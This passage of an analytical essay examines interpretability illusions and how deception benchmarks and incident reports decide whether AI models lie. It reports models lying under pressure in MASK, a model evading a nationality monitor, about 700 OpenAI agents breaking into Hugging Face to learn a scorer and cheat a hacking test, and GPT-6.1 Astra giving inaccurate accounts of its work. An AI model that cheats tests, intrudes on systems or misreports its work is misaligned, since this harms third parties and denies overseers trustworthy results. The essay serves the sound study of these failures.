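| What we swap in | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The sum h1 + h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, we change the sum of h1 and h2 from 1 to 5 but keep their difference at 1. The sum passes the test as well as h3 does. It gets its information from h1, which is disconnected from the output, and its effect from h2, which is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap creates a route through the network that is inactive in ordinary runs.

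They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task where the model has to name the person who receives something. The researchers looked for a direction that records which name came first, and swapped the value along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They searched in an MLP layer, a block that processes each token separately and that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They also searched in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

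To check for the illusion, they removed the part of each direction that later computation ignores and repeated the swap. They could only approximate that part for the residual stream.

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | How often it chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
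| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, while the one in the residual stream kept most of it. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what the layer had learned.

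In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check also rejects h3 in the three-neuron network, although Makelov and colleagues consider h3 faithful. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of h3 that the output ignores, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. They argue that a faithful representation will usually have such a part, because nothing forces a network's normal activations to avoid directions that later layers ignore.

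However, the figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1, and if we restore that length, the output is 5. This improves the result, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make it worse. But the illusory direction then gives 5 too, because the output depends on only one combination of the neurons, so both directions leave the same remainder. At the reduced length, the illusory direction does better than h3, with an output of 2.6. The check therefore cannot pick out the faithful direction in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where later layers read many combinations of neurons from the MLP layer.

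Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The model gets 91.6% of the sentences right, so they regard a swap that produces the wrong name only 4.2% of the time as a failure to find anything. They point out that the model's preference for the right name can fall by about half when that name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, which doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so three parts with an effect of this size could together change it.

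The two groups agree on more than this suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results, with about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Neither group concludes that GPT-2 relies on the MLP layer for the order of the names. They disagree about whether a direction like h1 + h2 is an illusion or a fact about the network. Wu and colleagues compare the three-neuron network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways.

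Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-neuron network. If we rotate the network's axes, the illusory direction takes the place of h3, much as "grue" and "green" can swap roles. They argue that this is less of a problem in a real language model, where the rotation would have to mix parts that seem to have different functions. Their defence therefore relies on a form of naturalness that treats the network's own components as the natural units.

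### Staying within normal activations

Swapping h1 + h2 sets h2 to 2, although h2 is always 0 in an ordinary run. One possible restriction is to allow only interventions that produce activations the network could produce by itself. This restriction would also exclude the map for the umpire network, which relied on values that never occur.

But swapping h3 also breaks this rule, because it gives h1 = 1 and h3 = 5, and these neurons are always equal in ordinary runs. Most useful interventions separate things that normally go together, so a strict version of the rule would exclude nearly all of them.

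Sutter and colleagues mention a distinction that Satchel Grant and others draw between harmless and pernicious departures from normal activations. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a hidden route. The mismatch between h1 and h3 is harmless because nothing uses h1, while setting h2 to 2 is pernicious. Ruling out pernicious departures is still not enough, because a gerrymandered variable can also work through a direction that the network uses all the time.

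### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues begin with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They imagine adding one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine and affects nothing, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. We can define a variable halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping this variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman can change "is" to "are", although gender has no effect on the verb in either model.

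A parasite feature combines two causally unrelated directions, one that separates inputs and one that steers outputs. The illusions that Makelov and colleagues describe are a special case. In general, the network may use the first direction for some other purpose, and the second may be active in ordinary runs.

Their theorem gives three conditions under which a linear map can join two such directions and pass the abstraction test:

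1. Steering: moving activations far enough one way along some direction produces one output, and moving them far enough the other way produces another.
2. Discrimination: a second direction separates the inputs into two classes, with a gap between them.
3. Sufficient separation: the classes are far enough apart, and each is compact enough, for one map to handle swaps both between classes and within them. The two directions also must not be parallel.

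A numerical example illustrates the third condition. Suppose the discriminating and steering directions are at right angles. On the discriminating direction, one class lies below −2 and the other above 2, and members of the same class differ by at most 0.5. On the steering direction, ordinary activations lie 0.6 to 1 from the centre on either side, and the output is certain for any activation more than 0.2 from the centre.

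A joined variable takes the difference between two inputs along the first direction, multiplies it by some factor and adds the result along the second. With a factor of 0.5, a swap between classes moves the activation along the second direction by more than 2, and 1.2 is enough to take it from one end of the normal range past the opposite threshold. A swap within a class moves it by at most 0.25, less than the 0.4 needed to reach a threshold. Any factor between 0.3 and 0.8 would work.

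In general, let d be each class's minimum distance from the centre and r the largest difference within a class, both on the discriminating direction. On the steering direction, let s be the threshold, m the largest distance of an ordinary activation from the centre, and g the smallest distance from an ordinary activation to a threshold. A suitable factor exists if

g/r > (m + s)/(2d)

Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations. Rotations cannot multiply a difference in this way, so the classes have to be further apart to begin with.

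The theorem also seems to need the assumption that the network's ordinary outputs match the algorithm's. Replacing an input's activations with its own changes nothing, so every swap can fit the algorithm only if those outputs match. This is true of a network that solves the task, but not of one whose verbs don't vary with gender.

### A verb that depends on gender

Sutter and colleagues tested this in pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. They looked for an algorithm that uses singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". English has no such rule, and the subjects were all singular, so the model should prefer "is" every time.

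The researchers used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotates all the activations and then applies a further linear map to only two of the new coordinates. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, this map could make the verb depend on the subject's gender in 50 pairs outside the training set. It had a strong effect in many layers, and plain rotations worked less well.

The more flexible map did not outperform rotations in every model. A higher score means that the swap changes the odds of the verb more. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best scores were 2.83 for the more flexible map and 2.03 for rotations, but in GPT-2 Medium they were 2.46 for the more flexible map and 2.53 for rotations. Rotations may therefore have found a parasite feature in GPT-2 Medium, although Sutter and colleagues leave the cause open.

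This result is harmless in practice because nobody would seriously propose that a language model follows such a rule. The second task is more worrying because its proposed variable is plausible.

### Carrying the one

To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of such two-digit sums right, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that the model might use a carry variable. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change its answer from 91 to 81.

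Earlier work had failed to find the carry variable with rotations. The more flexible map found it, and also worked on sums outside its training data. A researcher could easily conclude that the variable was already there and that rotations were too simple to reveal it.

Sutter and colleagues therefore moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space they had found and recorded how the answers changed. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. When they did the same for genuine subject-verb agreement in number, the two directions could line up.

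Using the carry direction to change the answer by other amounts also worked for every number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying has nothing to do with adding 3 to an answer, so the variables for these amounts are clearly parasitic. A high score for 10 is therefore weak evidence that Llama uses a real carry variable. These results don't prove that the variable for 10 is also parasitic, since a network with a real carry variable might allow the same changes.

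### New inputs

A learned map can fit its training examples too closely, which is one reason to test it on new inputs. For example, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that this only matches the model to an uninteresting algorithm that returns whatever answer the other run gave. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

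Parasite features can pass this test. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama short reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map so that the subject, entertainment or food, would control whether the model called the review positive or negative. On reviews with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swapping the subject still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other, on average.

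Testing on new examples of the same kind is therefore not enough. The illusory direction in GPT-2 Small also worked with new names, places and sentence patterns. If one direction separates a whole category of inputs and another steers the outputs, a combination of the two will work for new members of that category too. A better test uses cases where the proposed algorithm and the suspected real mechanism would give different answers.

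### Whether the network needs the variable

Geiger and colleagues adopt an account of representation on which part of a system represents something only if the part carries information about that thing and the system uses the information for the task. We might therefore count a variable only if removing it disrupts the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Sutter and colleagues did this for the carry task. Removing the two-dimensional subspace they had found lowered Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. The drop is small, but it is more than twice the variation they report for the random subspaces (0.13 percentage points), so the subspace they found may have played a minor part.

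They warn that the result is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can compensate for removed parts. Removing a part is a form of the but-for test, and it can fail for the same reason that test fails in the story of Suzy and Billy. When researchers remove the variable a network was using, a backup may take over, as Billy's rock would have if Suzy had not thrown hers. To apply the Halpern-Pearl solution, researchers would have to find the backup and hold it at its value in the original run.

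The test can also err in the other direction, since removing a variable can spoil a behaviour simply because the variable overlaps with something else the network needs. The test cannot be applied to the gender task, because the model never makes verbs depend on gender.

### Joining "knows it is false" to "says it anyway"

The same trick could make an honest mistake look like a lie. The following constructed example is inferred from the theorem. Sutter and colleagues do not report it.

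Suppose the shop's assistant tells customers whatever the website shows. It also reads the stock list, but uses it only to reorder coats. Let T be 1 if the coat has sold out and −1 if it is in stock. Let W be 1 if the website lists the coat as available and −1 if not. The assistant says "available" if W is above 0 and "sold out" if W is below 0.

An investigator collects complaints, all from days when the website was wrong. In every complaint T equals W, so the assistant said "available" when the coat had sold out and "sold out" when it was in stock. The investigator proposes that the assistant knows the truth from T and says the opposite.

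To test this, the investigator uses a linear map to re-describe the activations as Y1 = T and Y2 = W − T. Since W = Y1 + Y2, swapping Y1 between two complaints changes W as well as T. The assistant's answer then changes exactly as the lying algorithm predicts, although T has no effect on the answer in ordinary runs.

| Test | Does it expose the joined variable? |
|---|---|
| Natural properties | No. The stock and the website's listing are both natural things to represent. |
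| Linear maps | No. Y1 and Y2 are weighted sums of T and W. |
| Normal activations | No. After a swap, T and W have the values they had in the other complaint. |
| More complaints | No. The website is wrong in these too. |
| Days when the website is right | Yes. The algorithm predicts a lie, but the assistant tells the truth. |
| Removing Y1 | No. Setting Y1 to 0 also sets W to 0, so the assistant has no answer and Y1 seems necessary. |
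| Removing T but keeping W | Yes. The answers stay the same. |

Removing the whole two-dimensional subspace, as Sutter and colleagues did with Llama, would not expose the problem either, because it would also remove W. Both tests that succeed separate T from W. The simplest way to separate them is to change the stock list in the prompt and leave the website unchanged. This also avoids the problem of backups, because it changes every copy of the information at once.

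If the answer stays the same, it does not depend on what the assistant knows about the stock. If the answer is also the only decision in the causal model, the assistant has no functional belief that the coat has sold out, so its false answer is not a lie. It could still be deception, depending on what the assistant intends.

An investigator who doesn't know about the website may not think of these tests. In the gender task, the researchers already knew that the two directions should be unrelated. They suggest two sufficient conditions for being "unrelated", but do not define the term exactly. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number. This will rarely help with deception, because what is true and what people say are related in almost any text. The other is that moving along the first direction does not change how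 far one must move along the second to change the network's output. An investigator can test this, but only after finding the two directions separately.

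## How deception tests and incident reports fix the model

An investigator could test whether the shop's assistant lied by changing the stock list and seeing whether its answer changed. Evaluators who test many language models on hundreds of questions, or who investigate an incident afterwards, can rarely do this for every statement, so they rely on rules set in advance for what counts as a belief or an intention. Each rule is a choice about the causal model, though its users seldom describe it that way.

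### A benchmark for lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested about 30 language models on 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about the proposition, for instance in a press statement. In most examples, separate prompts ask about the same proposition neutrally.

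Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something one does not believe in order to make someone else believe it. To apply this definition, they make four choices:

- The act is a single reply to the pressure prompt.
- The belief is the model's answer to the neutral question. They ask it three times, with two related questions for yes-or-no propositions, and record "no belief" if the answers are inconsistent.
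- The intended outcome is that an audience accepts the statement. They wrote the prompts so that someone could plausibly use the reply to mislead, but do not check what the model intended.
- The alternatives are to tell the truth or to avoid answering. Neither evading the question nor leaving out information counts as lying.

Another language model sorts the replies. On 150 examples, the final verdicts agreed with the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time.

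The table gives results for six of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier. In the third column, a model counts as lying on an example if it lies in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model | Lies in one attempt | Lies at least once in ten | States the truth in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 59.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 21.8% |
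| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 46.7% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 35.8% | 13.9% |

Changing the act from one reply to ten reverses some of the rankings. Llama 3.1 8B lies less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one attempt but more often in ten. The one-attempt measure suits someone who wants to know how often users hear lies, while the ten-attempt measure suits someone who needs a model that never lies.

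How a test scores evasion matters even more. Of all the models tested, Llama 3.2 1B lies least often, but it also states the truth least often. In the other 73% of cases, it avoids the question or has no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues score honesty as the share of examples without a lie, so this model gets the best score.

The same choice affects one of their main findings, that models trained with more computing power are less honest. The correlation weakens when they leave out examples where a model has no belief, and it disappears when they also count any lie in ten attempts.

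To check that the false statements were lies, the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether its previous reply had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could tell the statements were false, but weaker evidence that it meant to mislead anyone, since an actor would also admit after a play that his lines were untrue.

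### Cases that resist a label

Researchers who build deception detectors need individual examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, not just an overall rate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that such examples are lacking.

They adapt a distinction from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would act differently if the player's beliefs about the opponent were different. The three researchers want detectors for this last kind of deception, which is also the kind that the formal definition of intention describes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be an example of the second or third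 kind. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

The table gives five of their cases. The last column adds the modelling choice on which each label depends.

| Case | Why it looks like deception | Another explanation | What the modeller has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a secret agent, a model assures the President that a facility is secure after a breach | It contradicts a fact in its instructions | It is writing fiction for the user | The audience |
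| Playing a trading bot, a model makes an illegal trade and hides the reason from its boss | The boss would be misled | It is playing the part it was given | Whether the target is the boss or the real user |
| A model describes loan applicants of some nationalities more critically | This gets round a monitor that penalises any mention of nationality | Training has given it a habit | Whether the decision is one summary or the whole policy |
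| A model gives a wrong answer to someone who claims to be making a biological weapon | It knows the right answer | It has followed an instruction to reply with one letter, while declining to help | Whether refusing was an alternative |
| Gemini says that it is Qwen, another company's model | It normally says it is Gemini | Its instructions have changed its belief | The conversation that determines its belief |

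The secret agent example comes from MASK, in a group where the instructions supply the facts and nobody separately asks the model what it believes. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its upright posture and steady voice, then assured the President that everything was secure. Under MASK's rules, this is a lie. But under the formal definition, a model that is writing a scene for the user does not intend the President to believe the facility is secure, because it would have the same reason to write the scene if that belief were guaranteed.

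The researchers also asked several Google models whether they would expect such instructions in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of the MASK scenarios unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. These answers suggest that the model may see the scenario as fiction, but the question itself could have led it to doubt the scenario.

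In the biological weapon case, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted the user to rely on the wrong answer would have had good reason to hide that aim. The researchers mention another possibility, that Gemma wanted to deceive but could not suppress its usual disclaimer.

The case of Gemini and Qwen shows why it is risky to assume that a model's belief in one conversation holds in another. After most MASK prompts, Gemini identified itself as Gemini once it was told to stop role-playing. After being told that it was Qwen, however, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen unless the researchers presented convincing evidence or used prompts close to those that break a model's safety training. If Gemini had only been obeying an instruction, "Pretend you are Qwen" should have worked as well, but it did not. Comparing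 the claim to be Qwen with Gemini's answer to a neutral question in a fresh conversation would still make the claim look like a lie. Ren and colleagues try to prevent this error by avoiding prompts that offer new evidence.

The verdict in the loan case depends on whether we place the decision in training or in the writing of each summary. During training, the model's summaries changed in response to the monitor's penalties, so its policy adapted to the monitor. This does not mean that the model takes the monitor into account when it writes a particular summary. To test this, one could tell the trained model that nobody will check its summaries and see whether it starts to mention nationality. If the critical language stays the same, it is probably a habit.

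One way to avoid such doubts is to use only cases where a model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. The three researchers consider labels based on such statements generally unambiguous for current models. However, this method labels deception as honest when the model does not write about it, and a detector tested on these labels might only be detecting the words that state the intention.

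### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Written reasoning was also the main evidence about motive in the largest incident of 2026. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a test of their hacking skills. According to an early report by The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. The research nonprofit METR then investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the program that scored the test worked.

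The investigators' explanation depends on a mistake the agents made. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had hacked its target. The agents had already found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks, some of which were impossible. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the flags. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included this check.

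We can apply the formal test of intention to an agent that believed this. If knowing how the scorer works would let the agent pass, the verdict on its intention depends on what we compare the attack with.

| What we guarantee | Is attacking still better than trying to trick the scorer in other ways? | Is attacking still better than giving up? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct flag | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of how the scorer works | No | Yes |
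| A passing score | No | No |

The agent intends to learn how the scorer works if we compare its attack with trying other tricks, but it intends only to pass if we compare the attack with giving up, because an agent that has given up would not use the knowledge. The investigators' finding fits the first comparison, which is the natural one for explaining why the agents chose this attack over their other schemes for cheating.

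The analysis so far uses the agents' own model. In a model of the actual scorer, submitting the flag would have been enough, so the attack gained them nothing and they count as having no intention under the definition. They did have a purpose, but it can be identified only by using their mistaken model, as with the AI agent that hid its capabilities from a human who could see them anyway.

The attack can also be described as getting into another company's systems, learning about a scorer or trying to cheat on a test. Under either account of the motive, the agents needed the unauthorised access as a means, so they intended it. Neither motive required them to harm Hugging Face, so any harm was a side effect. Which motive they had matters more for prevention. Keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would not have removed the main reason for the attack, but telling the agents what the scorer checked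 might have.

Whether the agents meant to deceive anyone depends on the target. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer. If the scorer checked only the flag, how an agent got it didn't affect the score. The scorer therefore had no functional belief that the agent had followed the rules, so the agents could not have deceived it about this. The people who relied on the scores might have rejected a score if they had known how an agent got it, so a successful cheat could have deceived them, though this doesn't show that the agents intended it to.

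"The main motive" also summarises the reasons of hundreds of agents. Greenblatt reports that in their written reasoning, agents most often cited learning about the scorer, but that others wanted solutions to specific tasks, or shared infrastructure and login details. In related experiments, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. We can't explain this if we assume that each agent cared only about its own score. To reach a verdict about one agent, we need to know that agent's reasons and payoffs.

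The evidence also has weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. A more direct test of the motive would be to put similar agents in a sealed copy of the test, tell them that the flag alone is enough, and see whether they still look for information about the scorer.

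### The deception measure for GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the evaluations, so the press accounts describe the model's behaviour but not how it was measured.

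The reports also describe the model's behavior differently. Free Press Journal calls the model more deceptive. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes it as less reliable at explaining what it had done, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says it was not honest with testers about this. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who speaks more neutrally of "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

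In all these versions, the act is the model's account of its own work, and the comparison is with the previous model. None of them explains how OpenAI determined what the model believed or intended. An evaluator could compare the account with a record of the model's actions, but this assumes the model still knew everything in the record. Suppose a model runs forty checks on a program, one fails, and it tells the user that all of them passed. It may have hidden the failure or lost track of it. To tell these apart, a researcher could show the model the failed check just before it writes its account. A model that had lost track should then mention the failure, while one that was hiding it might still leave it out.

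The decision not to release the model is reasonable under both explanations, since users would get false accounts either way. The best remedy may differ, because a model that loses track of its work might only need a better record of it. According to Engadget, OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and to use training that rewards the correct behaviour.

### When a fixed definition is enough

Evaluators can answer much of this by saying that they often want to compare models, not to discover what any of them really believes. If they apply the same definition to every model, the comparison can be useful even if philosophers would dispute some of the labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* partly supports this reply, noting that Ren and colleagues present MASK as a measure of how prone a model is to lie, not necessarily as a way of labelling individual cases. It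 also suggests that specifying exactly which behaviours a detector should catch could be more practical than defining deception in general.

The reply works well when evaluators care about the behaviour itself. A company that needs accurate accounts of what its software did can count the inaccurate ones without asking about intentions. The reply also works fairly well for comparing two versions of one model on the same prompts. For example, Ren and colleagues raised the honesty score of Llama 2 13B by 8.8 percentage points with an instruction to be honest, and by 13.1 points with an adjustment to its internal activations. But the instruction may have made the model less likely to treat a scenario as fiction, rather than less likely to deceive.

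Comparisons between different models are less reliable, because the definition may misclassify some models more often than others. Suppose an older model makes 40 false statements in 100 scenarios and treats every scenario as real. A newer one makes 50, but 30 of them are in scenarios it treats as fiction. The newer model is less honest by the fixed definition, but it makes only 20 false statements in earnest, compared with the older model's 40. The evidence from Google's models suggests that these errors could grow as models improve, though it does not show how large they are.

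Testing a deception detector requires correctly labelled examples as well as a fixed definition of deception. If half of the examples labelled "deceptive" are role-play, a detector that catches only genuine deception will seem to miss half the cases, and one that only recognises fiction will seem to catch half.
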